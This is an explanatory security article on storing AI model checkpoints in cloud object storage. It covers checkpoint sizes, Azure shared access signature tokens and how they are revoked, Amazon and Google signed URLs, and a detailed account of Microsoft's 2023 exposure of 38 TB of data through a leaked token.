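# Exposed model checkpoints in cloud object storage: shared access tokens, missing access logs and ransom by re-encryption

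## How model checkpoints are stored in the cloud

Cloud object storage services, mainly Amazon S3, Azure Blob Storage and Google Cloud Storage, keep whole files under names and deliver them in response to web requests. AI developers use them to store training datasets, backups, finished models and checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), often with the other data needed to resume training where it stopped. A large model's checkpoint can be the result of months of computing, and anyone who can read its files can copy the model.

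Checkpoints can leak or disappear without any flaw in the cloud provider's software. An engineer may share a link that gives access to far more data than intended. Reads and writes may leave no record, because detailed logs are off until the customer turns them on. An intruder with a stolen key can re-encrypt the files with a key that only the intruder holds, then demand a ransom.

### Objects, buckets and accounts

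The service stores each file as an object in a bucket, a named collection with its own settings. Azure calls a bucket a container and groups containers into a storage account.

To change an object in cloud storage, a program usually uploads a complete replacement under the same name, whereas on an ordinary disk it could edit a few bytes in the middle of a file. The old copy stays in the bucket only if the owner has turned on versioning, a setting that keeps earlier copies when somebody overwrites or deletes an object.

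Permissions are nearly the only barrier between strangers and the stored objects. *Data from Cloud Storage* (MITRE, 2019) notes that there may be no application, such as a database, in front of the objects, and that clients fetch them directly through the provider's programming interface. The entry is part of ATT&CK, the American non-profit MITRE's public catalog of the tactics and techniques that intruders have used in real attacks (MITRE, 2026).

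A request to the service can change settings or act on stored data. Amazon calls the log entry for a settings change, such as creating a bucket or deciding who may read it, a management event. It calls the entry for reading, writing or deleting an object a data event. MITRE's *Cloud Storage* (2021) gives Amazon's GetObject request, which fetches an object, as its example of a read. Azure and Google make much the same distinction under other names. The distinction also applies to permissions, so a researcher can be allowed to read every checkpoint in a bucket without being allowed to alter the bucket itself.

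Changing storage settings can destroy data or expose it to theft. Buckets often have a lifecycle policy, a rule that moves or deletes objects after a set time. The entry on lifecycle-triggered deletion under MITRE's *Data Destruction* describes how an intruder with permission to edit that policy can have Amazon delete every object in a bucket after one day, without sending a delete request for any object. MITRE also records that Storm-0501, a criminal group, changed the settings of remotely inaccessible Azure storage accounts so that it could copy their data out.

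### What a checkpoint contains, and how big it is

Running a finished model requires only its weights, also called parameters. Developers commonly store them for this purpose at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each. The largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained its Llama 3 family, has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 GB at 2 bytes each.

A checkpoint for resuming training must hold much more than the weights. Most large models are trained with Adam or a close variant of it. Adam is an optimizer, a procedure that uses the errors on each batch of data to make small corrections to the weights. For every weight, it keeps a running average of recent gradients, which measure how the error changes as the weight changes, and another of their squares. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a paper on faster checkpointing, says that a run cannot successfully restart without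 this optimizer state, which accounts for most of a checkpoint's size. If the weights and both averages are stored as 32-bit numbers of 4 bytes each, the checkpoint needs 12 bytes per parameter, or about 4.9 TB for 405 billion parameters.

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) itemizes a checkpoint from a 166.7-billion-parameter model at the Allen Institute for AI. The 12-byte rule predicts a size of 1,863.29 GiB (a GiB is 2<sup>30</sup> bytes), or about 2.0 TB. The files on disk totaled 1,863.33 GiB. The extra 0.04 GiB held everything else the run needed to resume, including its step counters, its position in the training data and the state of its random-number generator.

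Not every full checkpoint stores 12 bytes per parameter. *FastPersist* (2024) counts 14, because it adds a 16-bit copy of the weights to Adam's 12 bytes. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives 980 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, which is the same amount per parameter. At 14 bytes per parameter, the 405-billion-parameter checkpoint would take 5.7 TB. Other runs save less. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on one of the Qwen models, the full checkpoint takes 923 GB and the weights for serving take about 225 GB. That ratio is roughly four to one, whereas 12 bytes per parameter would give six to one. Five terabytes is a fair round figure for a full checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model.

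Meta's report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, says that each processor saved between 1 MB and 4 GB, on a cluster of up to about 16,000 processors. That range is too wide to establish the total for Llama 3. Spreading 4.86 TB evenly over 16,384 processors gives about 300 MB each, which is within the range, but many other totals would fit too.

### Why training jobs write to object storage

Training jobs save checkpoints because hardware fails. Faulty graphics processors alone caused 148 of the interruptions in Meta's table for Llama 3 training. After each failure, the job restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then, so developers want to save often.

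The fastest place to save a checkpoint is a disk inside the training machine. *FlashNext-RL* reports about 70 seconds per save with this method, but the checkpoint is lost if the machine is replaced. A checkpoint that must outlast the machine has to be stored elsewhere. For Llama 3, Meta used Tectonic, its own general-purpose distributed file system, with 240 petabytes of storage across 7,500 servers. Most developers can't build such a system, but they can rent object storage. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* reports that object stores have become widely used for checkpoints, partly because they are easier to scale.

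In practice, a large checkpoint is stored as many separate objects. *Cosmos 3* (2026), which presents a family of models for robots and other physical systems, describes a typical arrangement in which each training process writes its own share of the checkpoint to object storage. Write times vary a lot, so saving runs in the background while training continues. For security, this means that a 5 TB checkpoint may be hundreds or thousands of objects, and that the training job needs write permission on the bucket for the whole run. If the job also deletes old checkpoints to save money, it needs delete permission too.

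Cloud accounts that hold checkpoints tend to accumulate other data. The cluster that writes checkpoints also reads the training data, and keeping both in one place is convenient because one set of permissions covers them and there are no fees for moving data between regions. A public release is often a copy of weights already stored in the account. Backups of laptops and project folders end up there too, because the space is cheap and somebody already pays for it. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but a credential for the whole account then gives access to the private checkpoints and backups as well as the model the team wanted to release. Microsoft's 38-terabyte exposure, which became public in 2023, started with a shared link that gave access to an entire account.

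Backups are also a risk because they often contain passwords and keys to other systems. MITRE lists TruffleHog, a tool that can scan Amazon and Google storage for these credentials.

### How a request proves its right to access

The most controlled method of access uses identities and roles. A person or program signs in, takes on a role with a stated list of permissions, and receives a temporary credential. The provider checks each request against the role's permissions. An administrator can narrow or remove the role without changing anyone else's access, and if logging is on, a log entry can be traced to a particular identity.

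A long-lived key is a secret string that works until someone disables or replaces it. Amazon's access keys normally belong to a particular user and carry that user's permissions, while Azure's account key belongs to the storage account and gives full access to everything inside. Engineers paste long-lived keys into scripts and configuration files because it is easy and lets the scripts run without anyone signing in. Copying those files also copies the keys, and MITRE names source-code repositories and logs as places where intruders find leaked credentials.

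A signed link is a web address that contains the permission to access stored data. Azure adds a shared access signature (SAS) token to the end of the address, while Amazon calls its version a presigned URL and Google calls its version a signed URL. The link specifies what its holder may do and when the permission expires, and a cryptographic signature prevents the holder from changing those terms. The recipient doesn't need a password or an account with the cloud provider, so signed links are convenient for sharing a model with an outside collaborator.

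A signed link works for anyone who has it. Suppose a researcher emails one to a colleague, who pastes it into a public code repository. Unless the link is restricted further, for example to a range of network addresses, anyone who can read the repository now has the same read or write access to the files as the colleague. Deleting the post does not stop someone who has already copied the link, which works until it expires or its owner revokes it.

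Anyone can access some buckets without credentials because the owner has made them public. This is reasonable for a model release but a serious security failure for a private checkpoint. MITRE calls such misconfigurations a common problem. For anything meant to stay private, it advises using temporary tokens instead of permanent credentials, especially for people outside the organization. Whether a signed link counts as temporary depends on the expiry date its creator chose.

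### Theft, alteration and loss

The damage that an outsider can do depends on which permissions the credential carries.

An attacker needs only read permission to steal a model. Copying leaves the original objects in place, so training continues and nothing looks wrong. The 810 GB serving copy is enough to run the model and takes about 1.8 hours to download at a steady one gigabit per second. A full 5 TB checkpoint takes about 11 hours at the same speed. Closing the bucket afterwards prevents further copying but doesn't recover the data already taken.

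An intruder needs write permission to alter a checkpoint. They upload a changed file under the old name, and the next program or customer to request that name receives the substitute. The new file may contain different weights or, in some formats, code that runs when somebody loads it. One such format is pickle, Python's own format for saved objects. Attackers have used the same method against other software. MITRE's *Data Manipulation* (2020) cites SUNSPOT, malware that swapped a source file of the SolarWinds Orion software so that the finished product included a backdoor. This put everyone who trusted the supplier's files at risk, as tampering with a published model would.

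Checkpoints can be lost through deletion. *Data Destruction*, an entry in the attack catalog of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes an intruder who lists an account's buckets and the objects in them before deleting anything. Removing permission to delete is only a partial defense, because in a bucket without versioning an intruder can destroy an object by overwriting it. The size of the loss depends on what else survives. A developer who still has the serving copy has a working model, but without the optimizer state cannot resume training exactly where it stopped. The criminal group ShinyHunters has both collected data from insecure buckets and deleted buckets, according to MITRE's *Data Destruction* (2019).

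An intruder can deprive an owner of stored data by encrypting it, without deleting any objects. The current text of MITRE's *Data Encrypted for Impact* (2019) names an Amazon feature that intruders can use for this, server-side encryption with customer-provided keys (SSE-C). The caller sends a key with each request, and Amazon uses the key without storing it. If an intruder encrypts files this way, neither the owner nor Amazon can read them, as in the Codefinger campaign that Halcyon's *Ransomware Operators Continue to Hone Techniques to Encrypt Data on the Cloud* (2025) described.

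An intruder may also switch off the logs before doing any of this, which makes the harm to the checkpoint much harder to reconstruct. ATT&CK has a separate entry for disabling logs.

ATT&CK's numbers are convenient for matching these events to security tools and incident reports, if they are up to date. The current release is version 20.1, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October. The number for disabling cloud logs is the most likely to be wrong in older material. MITRE's *Impair Defenses* listed it as T1562.008, under the heading Defense Evasion. MITRE has since split that heading in two, according to its *Updates* (2026) for April, and *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) now lists the technique as T1685.002. The match for alteration is looser than the others because MITRE lists stored data manipulation for Linux, Windows and macOS but not for cloud platforms.

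| Event | ATT&CK technique | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Data from Cloud Storage | T1530 |
| Alteration | Stored Data Manipulation (closest match) | T1565.001 |
| Loss by deletion or overwriting | Data Destruction | T1485 |
| Loss by encryption | Data Encrypted for Impact | T1486 |
| Disabling of logs | Disable or Modify Cloud Log | T1685.002 |

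## How shared access signatures work and how they are revoked

Azure's signed links use three kinds of shared access signature (SAS) token: the account SAS, the service SAS and the user delegation SAS. The account SAS can give the widest access and is the hardest to revoke. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, a 2023 post by the cloud security company Wiz, describes it as the most popular kind. Microsoft's researchers leaked an account SAS token.

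### What goes into an account SAS

The creator of an account SAS sets its terms in several short fields. Microsoft's developer reference page, *Create an account SAS*, lists five required fields besides the signature: the storage interface version, the services, the resource types, the permissions and the expiry time.

The services field can cover any of Azure's four storage services, which are for blobs (Azure's word for objects), shared files, message queues and tables. The resource-types field sets the level at which the holder may act. At the service level, the holder can list the account's containers or change the service's settings. At the container level, they can create or delete containers and list what is inside. At the object level, they can work on the files themselves.

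The permissions field is a row of letters, such as r for read and l for list. Azure ignores any letter that doesn't fit the chosen resource types. Create permission lets the holder add a new file but not replace an existing one, while write permission allows both. Azure requires write permission to upload a file in blocks, which is the usual way to send a large file, so in practice the token for a training job that only adds checkpoints can also overwrite old ones. Other letters let the holder permanently delete earlier versions or remove an immutability policy, a rule that protects an object from changes.

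None of these fields specifies a container or a file, so an account SAS with read permission at the object level lets its holder read the objects in every container in the account. A researcher can't use this kind of token to share only one folder.

The optional fields restrict the token, so leaving them out makes it more permissive. A token with no start time works immediately, and one with no address range works from anywhere on the internet. If the protocol isn't set, Azure accepts both HTTPS and unencrypted HTTP requests.

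Two of the restrictions can block legitimate users. The address range accepts only public IPv4 addresses, but requests from machines in the same Azure region use private ones, so an address restriction would lock out a training cluster in the same region as its storage. A start time of "now" can also fail at first because computers' clocks differ, by up to 15 minutes in either direction according to Microsoft's *Create shared access signatures*.

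Here is an invented token, with a dummy in place of the signature. A lab has made it to give an outside partner one hour of read access:

```
sv=2022-11-02&ss=b&srt=co&sp=rl
&st=2026-12-01T09:00:00Z&se=2026-12-01T10:00:00Z
&sip=203.0.113.10-203.0.113.20&spr=https
&sig=DUMMY-SIGNATURE
```

| Part | Field | Meaning here |
|---|---|---|
| sv | Version | Use the 2022-11-02 rules |
| ss=b | Services | Blob storage only |
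| srt=co | Resource types | Containers and objects |
| sp=rl | Permissions | Read and list |
| st | Start | 9:00 UTC on December 1, 2026 |
| se | Expiry | 10:00 UTC the same day |
| sip | Address range | Eleven addresses at the partner's office |
| spr=https | Protocol | Encrypted requests only |
| sig | Signature | Proof that a holder of the account key set these terms |

The partner can list and download the files in any container whose name they know. They can't list the containers themselves, because that is a service-level operation and the resource types don't include the letter s. This gives little protection if the names are easy to guess.

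### Signing and checking the token

To sign the token, the creator's software writes its terms out as plain text, one per line and in a fixed order, starting with the name of the storage account. If the account is called examplelab, the text for the invented token is:

```
examplelab
rl
b
co
2026-12-01T09:00:00Z
2026-12-01T10:00:00Z
203.0.113.10-203.0.113.20
https
2022-11-02
```

A tenth line, for an optional setting that controls how Azure encrypts uploads, is blank here. The software then combines the text with the account key by a standard method, HMAC-SHA256:

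sig = Base64(HMAC-SHA256(K, S))

K is the account key and S is the text. SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns any input into 256 bits that look random. HMAC applies it twice, mixing in the key each time:

HMAC(K, S) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ S))

H is SHA-256, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and opad and ipad are fixed patterns. Base64 encodes the 32-byte result as 44 ordinary characters. Anyone with the link can read its terms and signature, but can't feasibly recover the key or sign different terms.

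When a request arrives, Azure rebuilds the text from the fields in the link, computes a signature with its own copy of the key and compares it with the signature in the link. If the partner changes the expiry year from 2026 to 2036, the signatures don't match and Azure refuses the request. The time, the sender's address, the protocol and the operation must also fit the token's terms. The example token would allow the partner to read a file but not delete one, because its permissions don't include d.

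### Why creating a token leaves no record

Azure can make this check without looking up the token. According to Wiz, when someone creates an account SAS in Azure's web portal, the browser downloads the account key and signs the token on the user's own machine. Azure doesn't log the signing or store the token, so an administrator can't find out how many tokens exist, who has them or what they permit.

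Azure can also sign an account SAS itself. Microsoft's *Storage Accounts*, a reference for its management interface, describes an operation that takes the terms of the SAS and returns the finished token. But this operation is optional, because anyone with a copy of the key can sign tokens on a laptop with no network connection.

More people can get the account keys than an owner may realize. The roles that let staff create and manage storage accounts also let them fetch these keys, which open all of the data, according to Microsoft's *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account*. This is true even though the roles don't give staff access to the data under their own identity.

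Turning off public access to an Azure storage account does not block links that contain a shared access signature (SAS) token. The public-access setting applies only to anonymous requests, which carry no credential. A request with a SAS token carries a valid signature, so Azure treats it as authorized. An administrator who sees that anonymous access is off therefore can't tell whether anyone still has a working SAS link.

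The same properties make tokens useful to an intruder who wants to keep access. Wiz cites a Microsoft report that attackers have issued themselves privileged SAS tokens as a backdoor. Resetting a stolen password or removing the compromised employee's role doesn't affect such a token, because its signature depends only on the account key. The defense is to replace the account keys after any intrusion that could have reached them, even if nobody has found such a token.

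### The three kinds compared

| Kind | What it can open | Signing key | Longest life | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account SAS | One or more services, across the whole account | Account key | No limit | Replace the key |
| Service SAS | A resource in one service, such as a container or an object | Account key | No limit | Replace the key, or change the stored access policy if the token uses one |
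| User delegation SAS | A container, a folder-like path or an object, and similar items in the other services | User delegation key | Seven days | Revoke that key, or change the signer's role |

A service SAS works much like an account SAS, but its creator can restrict it to a single container or file. In versions of the interface from before February 2012, a service SAS can last at most one hour unless it uses a stored access policy, which is a set of terms that the owner keeps on the server. Later versions have no such limit.

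A user delegation SAS does not need the account key. Microsoft introduced it for services that hand out links to customers. Microsoft's *Announcing user delegation SAS tokens preview for Azure Storage Blobs* explains that such a service previously needed the account key to sign the links, which granted it full control of the account even if it only had to give read access to a few files.

Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* describes the replacement. A person or program first signs in to Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, and then requests a user delegation key from Azure. The key lasts up to seven days and can sign any number of tokens in that time. A token stops working when the key expires, even if its creator set a later expiry date.

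Users still sign tokens on their own side, so Azure has no list of them. But each token carries the ID of whoever obtained the key, whereas an account SAS has no field for its creator. A service that issues many tokens can also put a reference number in each one, to match its own records against the storage log later.

The holder of a user delegation SAS gets only the permissions that appear both in the token and in the signer's own role:

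holder's permissions = signer's permissions ∩ token's permissions

If a researcher who may only read a container signs a token for reading and writing, the recipient can only read. Azure checks the signer's role when the recipient uses the token, so the token also stops working if an administrator removes the researcher's role. Such a token can never allow some operations, including creating, deleting and listing containers.

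*User delegation SAS for Azure Tables, Azure Files, and Azure Queues* (ellievail, 2026), posted on Microsoft's storage blog in January, extended user delegation tokens to those three services. Older Microsoft pages still limit the tokens to blob storage. *Prefix-scoped access for User Delegation SAS is now generally available* (despindola, 2026), posted on the same blog in April, describes how a creator can now limit a token to objects whose names begin with a given path. This suits checkpoints particularly well, because sharing one previously meant signing a separate token for each of its objects or opening the whole container.

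### Revoking a token

An owner can't cancel a single account SAS. The only remedy is to rotate (replace) the key that signed it. Azure then computes signatures with the new key, so every token signed with the old one stops working. Singh (2023), in *Working with Stored Access Policy to Control SAS*, adds that the owner must also update every application that uses the key directly. If training jobs use it to save checkpoints, the saves will fail until the jobs have the new key. A team may well hesitate to rotate the key mid-run, and the leaked link keeps working while they decide.

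Each storage account has two keys, and an account SAS doesn't show which one was used to sign it. The owner can identify the key from storage logs if logging was already turned on. Otherwise, the safe course is to replace both keys.

A stored access policy provides a way to revoke a service SAS. The policy is a record attached to a container, with a name and, optionally, a start time, an expiry time and permissions. The token refers to the policy by name, and Azure looks up the terms when a request arrives. According to Microsoft's *Define a stored access policy*, the creator can put some terms in the token and others in the policy, as long as no term is in both.

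Because some of the token's terms are now stored on the server, the owner can change them after sending the link. They can reduce read and write access to read-only, or move the expiry date into the past. They can also delete or rename the policy, so that every token that refers to it stops working. A new policy for the remaining users should have a new name, since old tokens refer to their policy by name. Microsoft says an update can take up to 30 seconds to take effect.

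A container can have at most five stored access policies. With more than five collaborators, some have to share a policy, and the owner can't revoke access for one without revoking it for everyone who shares that policy. Account SAS and user delegation SAS tokens can't use stored access policies.

The quickest way to revoke a user delegation SAS is to revoke the user delegation key, which invalidates every token signed with it. The owner can instead change or remove the signer's role. Neither method changes the account key, so applications that depend on it keep working. Microsoft warns that both methods may take effect after a delay, because Azure caches keys and role assignments, but it does not say how long the delay can be.

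### Restrictions an administrator can impose

The simplest precaution is to make links expire quickly. In its account of the leak by its researchers, Microsoft (2023) recommended a lifetime of one hour or less for every SAS link, with programs requesting new links as they need them. This works well for software but not for people who paste links into emails. An 810 GB serving copy, which takes about 1.8 hours to download at one gigabit per second, would need at least two links. A one-hour link in the instructions for a public model would expire before almost any reader could use it.

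An administrator can use a SAS expiration policy to set an upper limit on token lifetimes across the whole account. Azure compares the time between a token's start and expiry with this limit. A token without a start time automatically violates the policy.

Even with an expiration policy on, Azure by default still accepts requests made with tokens that last longer than the policy's limit, and only writes a warning to the log, if logging is on. Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures* calls this action Log and recommends starting with it, then moving to Block, which makes Azure refuse the request.

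Even Block doesn't cover a service SAS with a stored access policy. Azure may also not allow an expiration policy on an older account until the owner has replaced both keys, a disruptive step that owners tend to put off. The policy limits how long each token lasts but not how many can be created, so an intruder who still has the account key can sign a new one whenever the last expires.

Disabling shared-key access is a stronger measure. Azure then rejects every request that relies on the account key, including those with account SAS and service SAS tokens, but still accepts user delegation tokens. In an emergency, this setting cuts off a leaked account SAS even if the owner doesn't know which key signed it. The owner should still replace the keys before re-enabling shared-key access, or the old token will work again.

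Some Azure services use the account key to reach storage, and Microsoft warns that they will lose access if authorization with the key is blocked. Files kept in Cloud Shell, Azure's command line in a browser, become inaccessible if they are in that account. An administrator can check the account's records first to see who still uses the key, but Azure's metrics and logs group all three kinds of SAS together, so the administrator can't tell user delegation tokens, which will keep working, from the tokens that will stop working.

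People who can manage the account can turn shared-key access back on. A company can prevent this with Azure Policy, which enforces settings across many accounts. Microsoft's *Disable Shared Key authorization and enforce with Azure Policy* advises running the shared-key rule in audit mode first, to find the accounts that still allow shared keys, and changing it to deny once the company's applications no longer use them.

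For companies that can't give up the account key entirely, Wiz suggests blocking staff from the operation that lists the account keys, then replacing the existing keys. Nobody can sign a new account SAS or service SAS without a key, and replacing the keys invalidates any signed with the old ones. Staff can still create user delegation tokens. Programs that already hold the new key can keep using it, so this is less disruptive than disabling shared-key access, but if that key leaks, whoever gets it can sign new tokens.

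Wiz also recommends a separate storage account for anything shared with outsiders. An account SAS can't be narrower than the account, so the account's contents limit the damage it can do. If a lab publishes a model from an account that contains nothing else, no mistake in the token's fields can expose a private checkpoint. An overly permissive token could still let a stranger replace the public model, so the token also needs to be read-only.

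A new Azure storage account permits shared-key access until someone turns it off, although Microsoft recommends disallowing it. Microsoft has changed two other defaults, so new accounts no longer allow anonymous access or the copying of data to accounts in other organizations through Azure's replication feature. Those changes close some routes to accidental exposure but do not restrict signed links.

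### Tokens that work for one person only

Even with all of these measures, the token still works for anyone who has it. On February 26, 2026, Microsoft opened a public preview of a token without this weakness. *Public Preview* (ellievail, 2026) describes it as an extension of the user delegation SAS.

The creator of a token can put the recipient's Entra ID identity into it, and the recipient must then sign in as that identity to use the token. If the recipient pastes the link into a public code repository, a stranger who copies it cannot use it. If the recipient belongs to another organization, the owner of the storage account must enable a setting for cross-organization use. The feature costs nothing extra.

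It is also less convenient than an ordinary signed link, because the recipient must have an Entra ID identity, look up two identification numbers and send them to the creator before the creator can make the token. This is a small burden for a research partner downloading a confidential checkpoint, but it rules out anonymous public downloads. Microsoft's announcement, last updated on March 3, 2026, still described the feature as a preview, and Microsoft does not appear to have announced general availability since.

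### Signed links on Amazon and Google

Amazon's presigned URLs work on the same principle but have tighter limits. According to AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs*, the creator specifies one bucket, one object and one type of request, such as a download. Such a URL cannot expose a whole account by mistake, but sharing a checkpoint of several hundred objects takes several hundred links.

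The signer uses their own Amazon credentials, and the link grants no access that the signer lacks. With the current signing method, it lasts at most seven days, or 12 hours if the signer makes it in Amazon's web console. Many links expire sooner because a program that runs under a role signs them with temporary credentials. These links stop working when the credentials expire, often after one to six hours, even if the program set a later expiry date.

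Revocation also has narrower effects. When an administrator deactivates the signer's credential, all the links made with it stop working. Other things that depend on that credential can break too, but links that colleagues made with their own credentials still work. Amazon customers can also set a rule on the bucket that refuses any presigned URL whose signature is older than a set limit, such as ten minutes. This is stricter than Azure's expiration policy in its default form, because Amazon refuses the request.

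Amazon checks the expiry time when a request begins, so a download that starts just before the deadline can finish. If the connection drops after the deadline, the user can't resume the download. The holder of an upload link can use it repeatedly until it expires, and each upload replaces any existing object with the same name. If a lab sends someone a link to collect one file, the holder can therefore use it to overwrite that file later.

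Google's signed URLs, like Amazon's, each give access to a specific resource. The signer is usually a service account, an identity for a program rather than a person, but a user account can also sign if it has an HMAC key, a secret for making signatures. Google Cloud's *Signed URLs* gives a maximum lifetime of seven days (604,800 seconds) and says that a link works until it expires or someone rotates the key that signed it.

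A link signed with Google's command-line tool can last up to seven days if the signer has a private key file, but no more than 12 hours if Google manages the key, because Google Cloud can't guarantee that its own key will remain valid for longer. To issue longer-lasting links, the customer has to keep a secret file that could leak. A person also needs a role that permits signing with a service account, according to Google Cloud's *V4 signing process with Cloud Storage tools*. A link can overwrite existing objects only if the service account has delete permission, so a lab can withhold that permission and issue upload links that add files but can't replace any.

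### Whether an account SAS is safe to share

Wiz concluded that sharing files with outsiders through an account SAS is unsafe and that companies should avoid it. Microsoft responded in its post on the leak that it had found no vulnerability in Azure Storage or SAS tokens, and that customers who use the tokens correctly can improve both security and performance.

Microsoft is right that the cryptography worked. Nobody forged a signature or bypassed a check, and the leaked token allowed exactly what its fields permitted. Following Microsoft's advice to limit the token to reading one file and have it expire after an hour would also have prevented the harm.

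But customers can't apply all of that advice to an account SAS, because it has no field for restricting access to a single file or container. Microsoft's post also tells customers to prepare for leaks by associating their tokens with a stored access policy, and says that SAS access to one container can be revoked without changing keys. This is true of a service SAS, but Microsoft's reference page says that an account SAS doesn't support stored access policies, so a customer who leaks one can revoke it only by rotating keys.

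Wiz sells software that searches for leaked tokens, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but its main technical points match Microsoft's documentation. Both companies tell customers to guard an account SAS as carefully as the account key, which is hard to do after sending one to an outsider. Microsoft also recommends the user delegation SAS over the other two kinds. In September 2025, Microsoft (2025) urged developers to use OAuth by default instead of SAS tokens and account keys. OAuth is a standard under which an identified user or program signs in and receives a temporary credential.

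The lack of a maximum lifetime is the hardest part of the design to defend. Amazon and Google limit their equivalent tokens to seven days, and Azure does the same for its user delegation SAS. The leaked token was valid until 2051. With a seven-day limit, a stranger could still have used it in the first week, but it would have expired long before Wiz found it.

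## The Microsoft research exposure of 2020 to 2023

On June 22, 2023, Wiz told Microsoft that it had found an account SAS in a public code repository belonging to Microsoft's AI researchers. The token gave access to a whole storage account, including private backups. Wiz and Microsoft's Security Response Center, the team that receives reports of security flaws, published the two first-hand accounts of the case on the same day. The accounts agree on the main events, but Wiz gives much more detail about the token and the files, and only Microsoft explains how its own scanning had missed the link.

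### A download link for image models

The link was on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where developers publish code in project repositories and record each change as a commit. This repository, robust-models-transfer, held code and models for image recognition. It accompanied research into whether models that resist small, deliberate changes to their input images are easier to adapt to new tasks. Microsoft's *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning* reports that the researchers trained many models and made all of them available to download.

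The researchers had a good reason to publish a link, but they used an Azure storage address ending in an account SAS, which inevitably gave access to the rest of the account too. Its creator also gave the SAS full control, so anyone with the link could overwrite and delete files as well as read them. A read-only service SAS for the models' container would have let readers download the models just as well.

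Wiz found the link while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage. Shir Tamari, Wiz's head of research, said in TechTarget's *Microsoft AI researchers mistakenly expose 38 TB of data* that practically anyone could have discovered and exploited it. This is plausible, because everyone who followed the download instructions already had the credential and only had to notice that it gave access to more than the models.

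### The timeline

Wiz gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 20, 2020 | The token first appears on GitHub, with an expiry date of October 5, 2021 |
| October 6, 2021 | The expiry date changes to October 6, 2051 |
| June 22, 2023 | Wiz finds the token and reports it to Microsoft |
| June 24, 2023 | Microsoft revokes the token |
| July 7, 2023 | A new token replaces the old one on GitHub |
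| August 16, 2023 | Microsoft finishes investigating the possible impact |
| September 18, 2023 | Wiz and Microsoft publish their accounts |

The revocation came 1,069 days, or two years and eleven months, after the first commit. The link probably stopped working for about a day between the first expiry date and the renewal.

Wiz describes the renewal as an update to one token, but a new expiry date requires a newly signed token. The first token was public for 442 days before it expired, and the second for 626 days before Microsoft revoked it. Wiz tested the second and found that it gave full control of the account, but doesn't say whether the first had the same permissions. Full control is therefore well established for the last 626 days but only likely for the first 442.

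The link stopped working in October 2021, on its original expiry date, and the exposure would have ended if nobody had renewed it. Somebody extended it by 30 years the next day, presumably because the models could no longer be downloaded. Neither company says who did this or whether anyone reviewed the change.

Some press reports give the wrong dates. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Addresses Misconfigured Token Exposing 38TB of Microsoft Data* (2023) gives October 5, 2021 as the date of the first commit. That was the date the first token expired, and the error makes the exposure seem more than 14 months shorter than it was.

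Microsoft revoked the token within two days of Wiz's report and corrected the page on GitHub 13 days later. This was the right order, because editing the page doesn't disable copies of the link. During those 13 days, the download link on the page would not have worked.

### What was in the 38 terabytes

In addition to the public models, Wiz found 38 TB of private data in the account, including backups of two employees' workstations. The backups contained passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Microsoft Teams messages from 359 employees. According to Microsoft, both workstation owners had left the company.

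Neither company itemizes the 38 TB. Redmondmag described all of it as the two employees' backups, but Wiz says only that the backups were among the files. Chat messages take up little space, and 38 TB would be a lot for two workstations, so the account probably held much more than the backups. Trend Micro, another security company, describes the contents as employee backups and AI research artifacts. It is not publicly known whether the artifacts included unreleased checkpoints.

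At a steady one gigabit per second, an intruder could have downloaded all 38 TB in about three and a half days. The passwords and keys would have taken moments, and they were probably worth more to a criminal than the rest of the data.

### Where the two accounts differ

Microsoft doesn't say how much data was exposed or for how long. It calls the token "overly-permissive" but doesn't mention that the holder could change or delete files, and it describes the backups without mentioning passwords or keys. A reader who saw only Microsoft's account would know that strangers could read two former employees' files, but not that they could have replaced the models Microsoft was offering to the public.

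Microsoft also says that the leak exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Wiz doesn't report finding any customer data, so nothing contradicts the first claim. The second is harder to reconcile with a backup containing passwords to Microsoft services. It could still be true, because the passwords may have stopped working when their owners left, or the services may have required a second proof of identity. Microsoft doesn't give its reasons, and Wiz doesn't say that it tried any of the passwords.

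Only Microsoft could check the claim about internal services. Its investigation continued for 53 days after it revoked the token, long enough for a serious review, but the company published its conclusion without the evidence, so outsiders have to take the claim on trust.

### Whether anyone else used the token

Microsoft didn't say in its published account whether anyone besides Wiz had copied the private files. When TechTarget asked, a spokesperson said the investigation "did not identify any other unintended access."

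How reliable this answer is depends on the records the investigators had. Wiz notes that Azure customers must turn on logging of individual reads separately for each storage account, and pay for it. Neither company says whether this account had logging on, or how far back any logs went. Complete logs going back to July 2020 would make Microsoft's answer close to conclusive. Without logs, the investigators could have found no other access only because they had no records to check.

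Even with good logs, investigators couldn't have searched for a suspicious credential, because everyone who downloaded a public model used the same token as an intruder would have. They would have had to look for requests for files outside the public release. Without logs, they would have had only Azure's default metrics, which Wiz says cover up to 93 days. Those would have reached back only to late March 2023, less than a tenth of the exposure. The metrics also combine requests into totals, which might have revealed a very large download but not the theft of one password file.

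The two companies also do not say whether anyone checked the published models for tampering by comparing them with clean copies, although the token would have let a stranger replace the models.

### How secret scanning works

Secret scanning is an automatic search for credentials that people have published by mistake. It works because many credentials have a recognizable format. For instance, the public half of a long-lived Amazon access key usually starts with the same four letters. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* currently lists 532 patterns, and GitHub scans every public repository for free.

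When GitHub finds a credential from a cloud provider that takes part in its program, it alerts the provider. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners*, the provider then checks the credential and decides whether to revoke it, issue a new one or contact the owner. Some credentials come in two parts, such as an Amazon key and its identifier. GitHub sends an alert for these only if both parts are in the same file, which reduces false alarms but misses pairs split between two files.

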